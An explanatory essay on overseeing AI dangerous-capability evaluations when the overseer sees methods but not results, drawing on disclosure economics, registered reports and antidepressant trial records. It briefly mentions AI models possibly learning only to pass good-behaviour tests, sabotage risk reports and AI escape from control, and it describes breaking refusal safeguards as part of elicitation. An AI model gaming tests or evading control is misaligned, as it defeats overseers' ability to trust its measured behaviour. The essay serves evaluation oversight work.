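# Overseeing AI evaluations without seeing their results

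## What an overseer can see of an AI evaluation

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. A test of what a model can do or how it behaves, run to judge a risk, is called an evaluation. Usually the company that built the model, the developer, runs the evaluations, marks them and decides what they mean. The overseer, who checks the developer's work, may be a regulator, an outside auditor, a committee of the company's board or a standards body.

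Some arrangements let the overseer examine how the developer assesses risk and designs its tests, but not what the tests found. The developer faces some scrutiny without having to reveal its secrets. How much the overseer learns depends on which parts of an evaluation are informative, and a hypothetical example makes the parts easier to distinguish.

### An invented evaluation

A hypothetical developer has trained a new model and worries that it could help an untrained person grow a dangerous virus. Trying this for real would be reckless, so the developer tests something close to it. Its staff write 200 questions in which the model must find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. Working virologists answer the same questions and get 60% right. The developer makes 60% its threshold, the score at which it will treat the model as dangerous and add safeguards before release. The model answers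 each question five times, producing 1,000 transcripts that record everything that went in and came out. A second AI model grades the transcripts against an answer key. The score is 52%, and the developer releases the model.

Real evaluations have the same pieces. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes stand-in tasks for those that would be too dangerous to run, human baselines, and automatic graders that staff calibrate against expert markers. The institute wants each threshold to come with an advance statement of which results would count as crossing it.

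The 52% also depends on how hard the developer tried to bring out the model's full ability, an effort called elicitation. Testers reword the prompts, give the model software tools, train it further on similar tasks, or break the safeguards that make it refuse. The AI Security Institute says it has a long way to go before it could claim to bring out as much ability as a determined user might. A score can also overstate a model's ability if testers tune the model on the same questions they later score it on.

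Now suppose the transcripts show that the model refused to answer in 200 of its 1,000 attempts, and that the grader marked every refusal wrong. In the other 800 attempts, it gave 520 right answers, or 65%, which is above the threshold. A user who found a way around the refusals might well get that performance. When METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed OpenAI's tests of its gpt-oss-120b model, it asked the company to separate failures due to refusal from failures due to lack of ability.

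### Five things to see

An overseer of the virus test might see any of five things:

1. The plan: which danger the developer is testing for, the 60% threshold, when the test runs, and what happens if the model crosses the line. Developers put much of this in a safety framework, a document saying which risks they test for, at what thresholds they act, and how.
2. The method: the 200 questions, the answer key, the grading model, the five attempts, the elicitation.
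3. The raw results: the 52%, the 1,000 transcripts, and the logs of the software that ran the test.
4. The summary: whatever the developer writes up afterwards. It might print 52% next to the experts' 60%, or it might say only that the model did worse than experts.
5. The conclusion: that the model does not need extra safeguards.

Method-only oversight means seeing the first two and not the rest.

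Method and results are harder to separate than they appear in the list. The AI Security Institute writes down its methods, its elicitation rules and the expected form of its findings before it gets access to a model, a practice called preregistration. But it leaves out the final prompts and settings, because testers can only work those out once they have access. An overseer who reads even a careful method in advance therefore learns only what effort the testers intend to make, and needs the logs and transcripts to see what effort they made.

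Raw results usually reach the overseer through the developer, who could alter them. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated a developer that answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. They found that access to the models' internal layers was decisive for detecting this substitution in tests on 1,500 small classifiers.

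Reviewers seldom see exactly the first two items on the list. OpenAI tested whether a malicious actor could retrain gpt-oss for biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and METR's job was to review the methodology. METR also received preliminary results and transcripts from tests on a different model, o4-mini. But OpenAI did not share part of the plan, the internal thresholds it said it had set in advance.

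Reviewers of risk reports get more access. A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how dangerous a given model is. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both the redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR then obtained more nonpublic evidence in writing and in conversation. METR (2026) also had an unredacted report and other materials when it reviewed Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4.6. METR had even wider access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the danger of AI systems speeding up AI research.

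| Arrangement | Plan | Method | Raw results | Summary | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method-only oversight, in pure form | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| METR on OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, 2025 | In part; not the internal thresholds | Yes | Transcripts from another model | Yes | Yes |
| METR on Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, 2025 | As the report gives it | As the report gives it | Extra nonpublic evidence, written and spoken | Yes, unredacted | Yes |
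| METR on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 sabotage report, 2026 | As the report gives it | As the report gives it | "Other materials" | Yes, unredacted | Yes |
| METR on Anthropic's automated R&D risks, 2026 | As the report gives it | As the report gives it | Extensive nonpublic data | Yes, private version | Yes |
| AI Security Institute's own tests | Writes its own | Writes its own | Yes | Writes its own | Reaches its own |

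The automated R&D review suggests why the information in the right-hand columns is useful. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A reviewer who had read only the threshold's definition would have had no basis for that disagreement.

The public may see much less of an evaluation than the reviewer does. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely publish their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

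### Why results stay hidden

People who want to keep parts of an evaluation secret can cite trade secrets, dangerous content, the risk of leaking test questions, national security and legal liability. These reasons apply to different parts of the evaluation, and few apply to a score on its own.

The most common reason given for secrecy is protecting trade secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites details of computing power and training as examples of information too commercially sensitive to publish. Access to the model is also a worry. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders have used even an ordinary query interface to work out a model's characteristics, extract its training data and train imitations of it. These are reasons to guard the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone who has them run it), the training recipe and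 perhaps large numbers of transcripts, but they are poor reasons to withhold a result such as the 52%.

There are exceptions. A score on an unreleased model reveals the developer's progress to rivals. When an evaluation measures how much AI speeds up a company's own research, the finding may itself be the commercial secret. Anthropic told METR that its redactions on this question were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports, citing an unnamed person with knowledge of past dealings with the labs, that what the labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge the risk.

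Dangerous content is a better reason to withhold material, but it applies to less of it. A transcript in which a model correctly repairs a virus-growing procedure gives the reader instructions for growing the virus. A good elicitation method also serves as instructions, in a way, since it shows how to get harmful help from the model. The percentage of correct answers contains no such instructions, so this reason doesn't justify withholding it.

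Test questions need protecting for a different reason. If they leak into training data, later models may score well from memory, and the test no longer measures their ability. It is often the outside tester who keeps the questions secret. The AI Security Institute wants guarantees that developers will not log its queries, and it is looking for ways to share enough to make its results credible without revealing its full method. This reason for secrecy applies to the questions and the transcripts that contain them, but again not to the score.

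National security can justify keeping more of an evaluation secret. Working out how an attack might unfold can require secret information about methods and the people who might use them, so the plan and the questions can be sensitive. The finding can be sensitive too, and the institute says it is still working out how to disclose a result to the developer when national security may be at stake. But this is a reason not to publish the result, and hardly a reason to withhold it from a government overseer with the right clearance.

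Legal liability is the only reason for withholding results that applies squarely to the score and the conclusion, and it is also the reason that least benefits anyone except the developer. If someone later used the model to cause harm, a score of 65% in the developer's files could help a court find that the company knew of the risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes legal safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow best practice and no liability gap opens up. These protections would make it safer to look for bad results, but would not by themselves give a developer grounds to hide them.

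These reasons support method-only oversight rather poorly. The method includes the questions and the elicitation recipe, so an overseer who reads it in full already sees some of the material most worth stealing, while the score withheld from them is mostly harmless. If the need is to hide weights, questions and transcripts, an overseer can see the score without seeing those. This is the reason for running tests inside secure enclaves (protected parts of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read) and for using cryptographic proofs that a reported score is correct.

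Most of the reasons for withholding information are reasons to keep it from the public, and they apply less clearly to an overseer bound by a confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues accept that many safety details should stay confidential, but point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. They propose that auditors give full reports to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and a redacted version to everyone else.

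However, every additional reader is another possible source of leaks. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators working inside their offices could carry secrets to rivals, and one measure under discussion was having lab employees watch them work. Hackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole its key to public AI models in March and probed its systems in May, including a failed attempt to reach internal data. It believes they got nothing sensitive. The risk of leaks is a reason to improve the overseer's security at least as much as it is a reason to withhold a score.

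### Method review among other checks

Reviewing methods is an established kind of check in the AI industry. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, sorts outside assessments into three groups by purpose. Some bring in expertise that the developer lacks, others test the model using the outsiders' own methods, and confirmatory assessments examine work the developer has already done. Confirmatory assessments take three forms.

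In replication testing, the assessor reruns the developer's evaluation on the same model or one very close to it, with the original prompts and scoring rules. This can expose coding mistakes, biased grading, or scores that change sharply when someone rewords a prompt. Because replication is expensive, assessors tend to concentrate on results that are surprising or close to a threshold, and they have to know the results to choose which ones to replicate.

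In a methodology review, the assessor reads the test specifications, the justification for them, the scoring rubrics and the statistics to judge whether the test measures what it should, without re-running it. For a test about viruses, the assessor might ask whether the questions require skill that an untrained person would lack or only textbook microbiology, and whether they are so hard that even a dangerous model would fail. The Frontier Model Forum considers this review most useful early, while the developer can still change the design. It also says that a methodology review cannot catch implementation errors or problems that arise only while the test is running.

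In a holistic review, the reviewer follows the whole argument from evidence to conclusion, and so needs to see the findings. The Frontier Model Forum lists the faults that reviewers look for, including selective use of favourable data and treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on automated research in this way and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and questions that were too coarse.

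Method-only oversight consists of only the second of these three checks. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from a critical threshold. This is sensible advice for a developer, but it is hard for a method-only overseer to apply because they cannot tell how far the model is from the threshold.

A method review can, in principle, establish that the test could detect the danger, but not whether it did. Suppose an overseer starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the virus model is dangerous, and the review convinces the overseer that the test would put 90% of dangerous models above the threshold and only 10% of harmless ones. The chance of a score above the threshold is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%. Such a score would raise the overseer's estimate of danger to 0.18 / 0.26, about 69%, while a score below the threshold would lower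 it to 0.02 / 0.74, about 3%. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, the two estimates average 20%, so learning that the test is excellent does not change the overseer's estimate until the score arrives. The developer's decision to release the model may hint at the score, but an overseer who relies on that hint is trusting the developer to have followed its own plan.

The review may still be useful, because it can improve the test. OpenAI adopted 9 of the 17 recommendations that METR made on the gpt-oss work. A developer with a better test learns more about its own model, even if the overseer learns nothing more about it.

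For some dangers, an overseer cannot establish even that a test could work. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those tests. A reviewer of the virus test can ask virologists whether its questions are the right ones, but a reviewer of a test for loss of control has no comparable experts to ask and may need to see the results to judge whether the method is any good.

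## Incentives when only the method is reviewed

When an overseer reviews a developer's test plan but not the score, the developer still decides whether to run the test, how many times to run it, and whether to volunteer the result. Economists have studied these choices since the early 1980s, mostly with salesmen, manufacturers and company managers in mind, and much of what they found applies to AI developers.

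### When silence gives a developer away

If the overseer has no right to the results but the developer may show them, a developer with bad results may not be able to pass for average by keeping quiet. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed why, using the example of a monopolist who sells closed boxes holding anywhere from 0 to 100 apples. The seller may leave a box unlabelled but may not lie on the label. A buyer who finds no label should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have earned more by writing "at least three". By the same reasoning, "at least six" must mean exactly six, so the seller does best by disclosing the true number.

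The same argument applies to test scores. Suppose safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, where 1 is safest, and at first only developers scoring above 0.9 publish. The rest average 0.45, so a sensible overseer treats each of them as if it had scored 0.45, and every developer between 0.45 and 0.9 would now do better by publishing. Once they do, the average among those who haven't published drops to 0.225, which gives more developers a reason to publish. This continues until only the very worst have nothing to gain. Economists call this process unravelling, and Smith illustrates it with students' grade averages in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*.

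Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for what he called persuasion games, in which an interested party, such as a regulated firm, chooses what evidence to show a decision-maker, such as its regulator. The result depends on strong conditions: the overseer must be able to verify whatever the developer discloses, disclosure must cost nothing, and the overseer must know that the developer has a result to disclose. Milgrom noted that the decision-maker must in effect be able to check even the statement "I have reported everything I know."

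The condition about knowing that a result exists is the most likely to fail. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move their company's share price but not its future earnings. One answer is that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has none. In the same way, a developer with a bad result can pass for one that never ran the test.

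The amount of hiding depends on how likely it is that no test took place. Call that chance *p*, and let *T* be the cutoff below which developers keep their results to themselves. A developer that scores exactly *T* gains nothing either way, so *T* must equal the average score an overseer should expect from a silent developer. Some silent developers never tested, and these average 0.5. The others tested and scored below *T*, and these average *T*/2. Weighting the two groups by their size gives

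*T* = [0.5*p* + (1 − *p*)*T*²/2] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*T*],

which simplifies to *T* = √*p* / (1 + √*p*). If there is a 50% chance that the developer ran a test, results below about 0.41 stay hidden. At 90% the cutoff falls to about 0.24, and at 99% to 0.09.

An overseer who only confirms that tests took place therefore reduces hiding, even without seeing any scores. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which evaluators would announce which developer they had reviewed, why and when, but not what they found. It also describes an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings but not the announcement. If the formula holds here, a developer that used the clause would rightly attract suspicion.

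However, the overseer can infer something from a developer's silence only if the developer was free to speak. Smith points out that the chance *p* can also cover managers who have information but cannot credibly convey it, or who don't care about the share price. It should also cover developers whose policy is never to publish results. Suppose 10% of developers ran no test and another 40% say nothing whatever they find. Then *p* returns to 0.5 and the cutoff to 0.41, even though the overseer has confirmed that 90% of developers ran tests. An official rule that results are confidential could easily have this effect, because it gives every developer a respectable reason to say nothing.

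Publishing a result may also harm the developer. If the harm is equivalent to losing 0.1 from its score, and results are spread evenly as before, the developer hides every result below 0.2, even when everyone knows that the tests took place. Some of this harm can come from competitors. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that can warn the world about a dangerous capability only after finding evidence of it, so a warning reveals how far its research has got. Rivals may respond by investing sooner, and the most advanced laboratories withhold warnings most often because they have the most to lose. Ding also finds that adding a narrower, confidential channel can sharply reduce how often a warning leads rivals to invest sooner.

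### Running the test until it passes

Confirming that a test was run does not show how many times it was run. Suppose that on a test like the virus test, where a high score means danger, the developer must add safeguards if the model scores 50 or more. The model's true score, meaning the average it would get over endless repetitions, is 55. Each run has a standard error of 5, so scores typically differ from 55 by about five points.

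This model should fail, but a single run scores below 50 by luck about 16% of the time. If the developer runs the test five times and keeps the lowest score, the chance of a pass is 1 − 0.841⁵, or 58%. With ten runs it is 82%. On average it takes a little over six runs to get a pass, which is a small expense compared with delaying a major release. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) argues more generally that testers can exploit a regulator who ignores their profit motive.

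The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the developer reuses the same 200 questions, every run shares any error from the choice of questions, so the gain from luck alone would be smaller. But a developer can also change other things between runs. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists the model, prompts, sampling settings and reporting of results as choices that researchers can use, deliberately or not, to search for a welcome answer. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how the software around a model affects its measured safety, found that the choice of scoring method could create or reverse an apparent safety finding.

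All ten runs may follow the approved method exactly, so an overseer who has checked the questions, the grader and the threshold has no grounds to object. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) models this problem. Its receiver sees an additional experiment only if the sender discloses the outcome, and cannot tell how many others were run.

The overseer needs to know the number of runs to judge how much to discount a favourable result. In one of Milgrom's models, a salesman has many facts about a product, and the buyer has time for only a few. The salesman picks the most favourable, but the buyer knows how many facts there were and discounts accordingly. An overseer who knew about the ten runs could do the same by requiring the lowest of the ten to fall below about 44.4, instead of 50, which would bring the chance of a wrongful pass back down to 16%.

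Several rules about method would stop the developer from shopping for a score. They differ mainly in what it takes to enforce them.

The simplest remedy is to specify the number of runs and how to combine their results, so that repetition makes the test more accurate. If the developer must run the test five times and report the average, the standard error falls to about 2.2 and the model passes only about 1% of the time. But the developer has the model and the computers, so it can still practice in private until it finds settings that produce a low score. To prevent this, the overseer has to control something the developer needs, such as the questions, which an outside body could hold back until the day of the test.

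A second possibility is to log every run. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), a small study of software testing, did this. The researchers' program kept a record of each run and refused to start an experiment unless the registered protocol matched the stored copy byte for byte. One experiment needed repeated attempts. Before the fifth and last, the researchers committed to recording the result as missing if that attempt failed too. It failed, and they recorded the result as missing. This rule is compatible with method-only oversight because a developer could give an overseer a similar log that shows the date, model version and settings of each run but not the scores.

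Theoretical work also supports logging every run. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) studies a sender who may stop disclosing at some point but must disclose everything before it. Under that rule, a long series of private experiments reduces to a problem in which the sender gets only one test. In practice, the log is reliable only to the extent that the developer can't run the model outside it, and a developer that owns the logging software can copy the model to another machine. Enforcement would need records from the computers themselves, or staff who are willing to report unlogged runs and are protected if they do.

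The third rule is to register the plan in advance, including the threshold, the scoring method and the point at which testing stops. This prevents the developer from moving the threshold after seeing the score. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist, has an item on whether a publicly verifiable or timestamped plan existed before the evaluation. *Safety Under Scaffolding* calls preregistration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". Registration doesn't prevent rehearsals before the filing date. It also needs somebody to compare the plan with what the developer eventually reports, which an overseer who never sees the report cannot do.

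### The case for hiding results

A serious argument for hiding evaluation results is that developers will look harder for problems if nobody can punish them for what they find.

Suppose a test costs a developer 2 units. The test has a 0.2 chance of finding a problem, and fixing it early is worth 50 to the developer. But if the overseer learns of the problem, the developer loses 45 through delays, lawsuits and bad publicity. If results stay private, testing is worth 0.2 × 50 − 2 = 8, so the developer runs the test. If the overseer sees the results, that value falls to 0.2 × (50 − 45) − 2 = −1, so the developer doesn't test and any problem goes undetected.

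AI developers worry about the consequences of exposure. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) predicts that they will be reluctant to share stress test results that point to inadequate safeguards.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, give the fullest version of the argument. In their model, each firm decides whether to pay to learn how harmful its product is. If disclosure is mandatory, a firm that tests must publish whatever it finds. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm publishes good news and withholds bad news, and a firm that withholds can't be told apart from one that never tested, as in Dye's account. More firms test under voluntary disclosure because they can withhold bad results, and because a firm that doesn't test is suspected of withholding them anyway.

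Whether society gains is less clear. Buyers learn from some of the additional tests that certain products are safer than they thought, but they never learn about the bad results. Polinsky and Shavell show that either regime can be better for society, and say they could not find a simple condition for telling which. They do explain why firms may need encouragement to test. When demand falls in a straight line as price rises, a firm that must disclose captures exactly half of the social value of the information, so it tests too little. Allowing firms to withhold results partly offsets this.

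The effect of liability depends on the rule. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for harm only if it took too little care. Firms in the model therefore take enough care, never pay, and face the same choice about testing as they would without liability. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm its product does. Buyers know they will be compensated and stop caring about the risk, so requiring the firm to disclose makes no difference.

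The model assumes that the people harmed are the customers, so it fits dangerous AI somewhat poorly. Most victims of an engineered virus would never have bought anything from the developer. They can't protect themselves by buying less of a product when its maker doesn't disclose test results, and good news about other AI models does little to help them. The finding that firms test more when they may stay silent probably still holds in this case, but the finding that silence can be better for society seems much less secure.

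Other industries have tried to encourage candour without secrecy. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lessons, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) mentions a similar practice in pollution control, where government has tried to assure firms that it will generally not use their environmental audits against them. These schemes limit the punishment but still let the information reach people who can act on it. In the example above, the developer tests as long as it loses less than 40 from exposure. A promise of leniency that cut the loss from 45 to 35 would therefore be enough to get it to test, and the overseer could still see the results. The safe harbours that Brundage and colleagues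 propose for AI auditing would work the same way.

The other alternative is to make testing compulsory. A developer that loses 1 by testing will test anyway if skipping the test brings an expected fine of more than 1. Polinsky and Shavell concede that if government could perfectly regulate how firms acquire information, it should also make them disclose it, but they doubt that regulators know enough to regulate perfectly. They cite American rules that require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test against a flame for 30 minutes but not to check whether the smoke is toxic.

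A developer required to test may well choose a bad test. Suppose a superficial test costs 0.5 and finds the problem with probability 0.02. With full exposure, it is worth 0.02 × 5 − 0.5 = −0.4 to the developer, which is better than the −1 from the thorough test. Compulsory testing therefore works only if someone checks the quality of the test, which is the purpose of a method review. Once an overseer can insist on a thorough test, hiding the results no longer leads to extra testing, so most of the case for hiding them disappears.

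The argument for protecting results is strongest for exploratory work. An overseer can specify the questions and the number of attempts, but it is much harder to specify how imaginatively a developer's staff should try to bring out a model's abilities, or to require tests that nobody has thought of yet. The argument is weakest for the standard tests that a safety framework already promises. Even a legal duty to disclose does not guarantee disclosure. *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) models firms that comply only when the penalty for getting caught outweighs the benefit of staying quiet.

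### Regulating the plan instead of the outcome

Regulators in other fields often oversee how a company manages a risk without setting a target for the result. Coglianese and Lazer call this management-based regulation. It requires a firm to study its own hazards and write a plan for controlling them. They distinguish it from technology-based rules, which specify equipment or procedures, and performance-based rules, which specify outcomes.

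The main example is a food safety system called HACCP, short for Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. A meat plant must list what could go wrong at each stage of production and identify the points where it can control the danger. The company sets its own limit for each point, such as a temperature, and decides what to do when a reading goes over it. A developer's safety framework has much the same structure.

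Coglianese and Lazer think this approach makes sense when two conditions both hold. Outcomes must be hard or expensive for the government to measure, since otherwise it could set a target. Firms must also differ widely or change quickly, so that no single technical rule would suit them all. Chemical accidents are a good example. They are rare, no laboratory test can show that a plant handles its chemicals safely, and the American rules on preventing them cover thousands of very different sites.

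Advanced AI seems to meet both conditions. The outcome that matters most is a catastrophe that has not happened, and the technology changes faster than rules can. This is a decent argument for making developers write safety frameworks, but not for hiding test results from the overseer. The theory deals with outcomes that a regulator cannot observe, whereas an evaluation score is a measurement the developer already has. Food inspectors are allowed to see essentially all of a plant's HACCP records, including records of readings that went over their limits, and can take their own samples. The US Department of Agriculture also sets limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella*.

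Requiring firms to write a plan is enough if they will choose to act on it. Sometimes planning reveals changes that would save a firm money, and then the regulator only has to make the firm plan. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals relies on this. It requires firms to write plans for using less of the chemicals, but not to carry the plans out. In other cases, carrying out the plan costs more than it saves, so the regulator has to enforce that too. Coglianese and Lazer suspect that most cases are like this, with firms reluctant both to plan and to act.

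Forcing firms to act on what their planning finds can discourage them from planning, for the same reason that exposure discourages testing. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of a firm that sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a saving of $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will lead the regulator to make the firm spend $2 million on a measure that helps only the public, the expected value falls to −$100,000 and the firm would rather not plan. They propose requiring the planning too, and making it transparent enough for the regulator to evaluate the data independently.

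Developers that find a dangerous ability in a new model will often have an incentive not to act on the result, since adding safeguards or delaying a release is expensive. An overseer would therefore need to enforce any promise to act. But if a developer promises to add safeguards when a model scores above 60%, an overseer who doesn't know the score can't tell whether the promise applies, let alone whether the developer kept it.

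The best-known danger of regulating plans is that firms treat them as a paper exercise. They may spend as little as possible on the analysis, write the plan that is cheapest to follow, and leave out hazards that an inspector is unlikely to spot, particularly if they are expensive to fix. Coglianese and Lazer point out that management-based regulation relies on the firm because it knows its own hazards better than any outsider, and that this knowledge also lets the firm conceal them. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, conclude that such strategies can produce good results but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be the mainstay of environmental protection.

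The early years of HACCP in the United States show how much skill it takes to review plans. Food and Drug Administration inspectors visited fish processors once a year, and on about half of those visits the production line they had chosen wasn't running, so they could only read the paperwork. The Department of Agriculture had staff in every meat plant, but they could judge only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was good. When the department examined 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, and 42 of those had an incomplete hazard analysis. An expert can catch that sort of fault by reading the plan alone. To find out whether a plant falsified its temperature log, an inspector has to see the log and have an independent way to check it.

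## Evidence from medicine, psychology and pollution control

Psychology journals, drug regulators and environmental agencies have reviewed methods or plans before any results existed. In each field, researchers later obtained results, which provide some evidence of what the reviews achieved.

### Journals that accept a study before it has results

A registered report is a scientific paper that a journal agrees to publish before the researchers collect any data. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals have since adopted it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*, a guide for neuropsychologists.

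The researchers first submit their hypotheses, methods and planned analyses. Reviewers consider whether the question is worth asking and whether the study could answer it. If they are satisfied, the editor promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. The researchers then run the study and submit the full paper. They may add unplanned analyses, but they can make only minor changes to the plan, and they need the editor's approval for those.

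When the reviewers decide, they know about as much as a method-only overseer would, but they and everyone else see the results later.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The researchers' hypothesis was supported by 44% of the results in the registered reports, against 96% in the ordinary papers. *Preregistration in practice* describes this comparison and two others that found smaller gaps: 64% against 79%, and 48% against 66%. Both of the others grouped registered reports with ordinary preregistration, where no journal promises to publish the outcome. The promise may therefore matter more than filing a plan, although one of the two studies found similar average effect sizes under both formats.

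Some of the gap may come from differences in which studies use the format. A guarantee of publication is most valuable to researchers who expect a negative result, for instance because they are repeating an experiment they doubt. Registered reports would then contain fewer positive findings even if they did nothing to reduce bias. But this can't explain the 96% in ordinary journals. Even if every hypothesis that psychologists tested were true, and every study had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, only 80% of studies would find support. The ordinary journals must have been missing many failed studies or printing them as successes.

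Registered reports also seem to be better studies. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and no lower for novelty or creativity. Careful researchers may be more likely to choose the format, but this is less likely to explain the whole difference because half of the pairs shared a lead author or a journal.

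Before *Cortex* adopted the idea, the parapsychologist Martin Johnson had started a version of it at the *European Journal of Parapsychology* in the mid-1970s. In *Registered reports*, Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019) compared the registered and unregistered papers that the journal published over 17 years. They concluded that the approach probably reduced questionable practices, though they call their evidence circumstantial.

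### Antidepressant trials on file and in print

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives the plan for a drug trial before the trial starts. A company that wants approval for a new drug must then report the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, including the failures. Doctors mostly rely on journals, which print only what companies submit and editors accept.

Turner and colleagues compared the two records in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008). They searched the journals for each of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, which involved 12,564 patients.

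| FDA's view of the trial | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |

Of the 51 trials published in journals, 48 (94%) appeared successful, whereas 38 of the 74 trials in the FDA's files (51%) were successful. The published papers also overstated the drugs' effectiveness, by 32% overall and by 11% to 69% for individual drugs. Turner and colleagues could not tell how much of this discrepancy came from companies not submitting their failed trials and how much from journals rejecting them.

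Researchers could make a failed trial look successful by changing how they reported its outcomes. A trial's plan names the measurement that will decide whether the drug worked, called the primary outcome, and usually several secondary outcomes. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* covers 105 antidepressant trials, including the same 74. In ten negative trials, researchers made the published result positive by leaving out unfavourable outcomes or swapping a primary outcome with a secondary one. Without the FDA's files, nobody could have established that these trials had failed under their original plans.

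Reporting has since improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in an update to the earlier study, examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. All 15 positive trials were published as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, 7 (47%) were published as negative, compared with 11% for the older drugs. Published results exaggerated the newer drugs' effects about half as much as they had the older drugs'. But four drugs are a small sample, and five of the eight negative trials that were unpublished or misreported were of one drug, vilazodone. The researchers think new disclosure rules played a major part, but allow that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought much of the improvement anyway.

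In one of the newer cases, two trials of the drug desvenlafaxine had failed. The company's published paper combined them, used a different method from the planned one to account for patients who had dropped out, and reported a statistically significant result. When Turner and colleagues pooled the trials using the planned method, the result was not significant. An AI developer has a similar choice about how to count refusals, and in the invented virus test, that choice determined whether the model passed.

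An overseer who had read only the 74 plans in the original study would have had little chance of telling the 38 successful trials from the 36 unsuccessful ones. The FDA could tell them apart because it had the results. It also had the plans, so it could catch switched outcomes.

### Putting trials on a public register

A public register lets outsiders see that a trial exists and what it set out to measure. The US government opened one, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but few researchers used it at first. In 2004 leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and required sponsors, the people running them, to post their results on the site, normally within a year of finishing.

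Many sponsors of clinical trials did not report their results as the law required. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, looked at all 4,209 trials that were due to report by September 2019. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 41% of them and nothing for 36%. Compliance had stopped improving in mid-2018, and the researchers blamed weak enforcement.

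A more recent figure looks slightly better. An internal FDA analysis (2026) found no results for 29.6% of trials that were very likely to fall under the law. The two figures are hard to compare, partly because the agency did not disclose which years it examined, as the law firm King & Spalding pointed out in *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026). Even sponsors of successful drugs post late. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that results took more than a year to appear on average.

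Some results missing from the register are available elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* follows 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017, not all of which the law covered. Researchers posted results on the register for only 46% of the trials, but reported results somewhere, usually in a journal, for 81% within five years, leaving about a fifth unreported. They registered only 64% of the trials in advance, so for the rest nobody can be sure that the registered plan came before the data.

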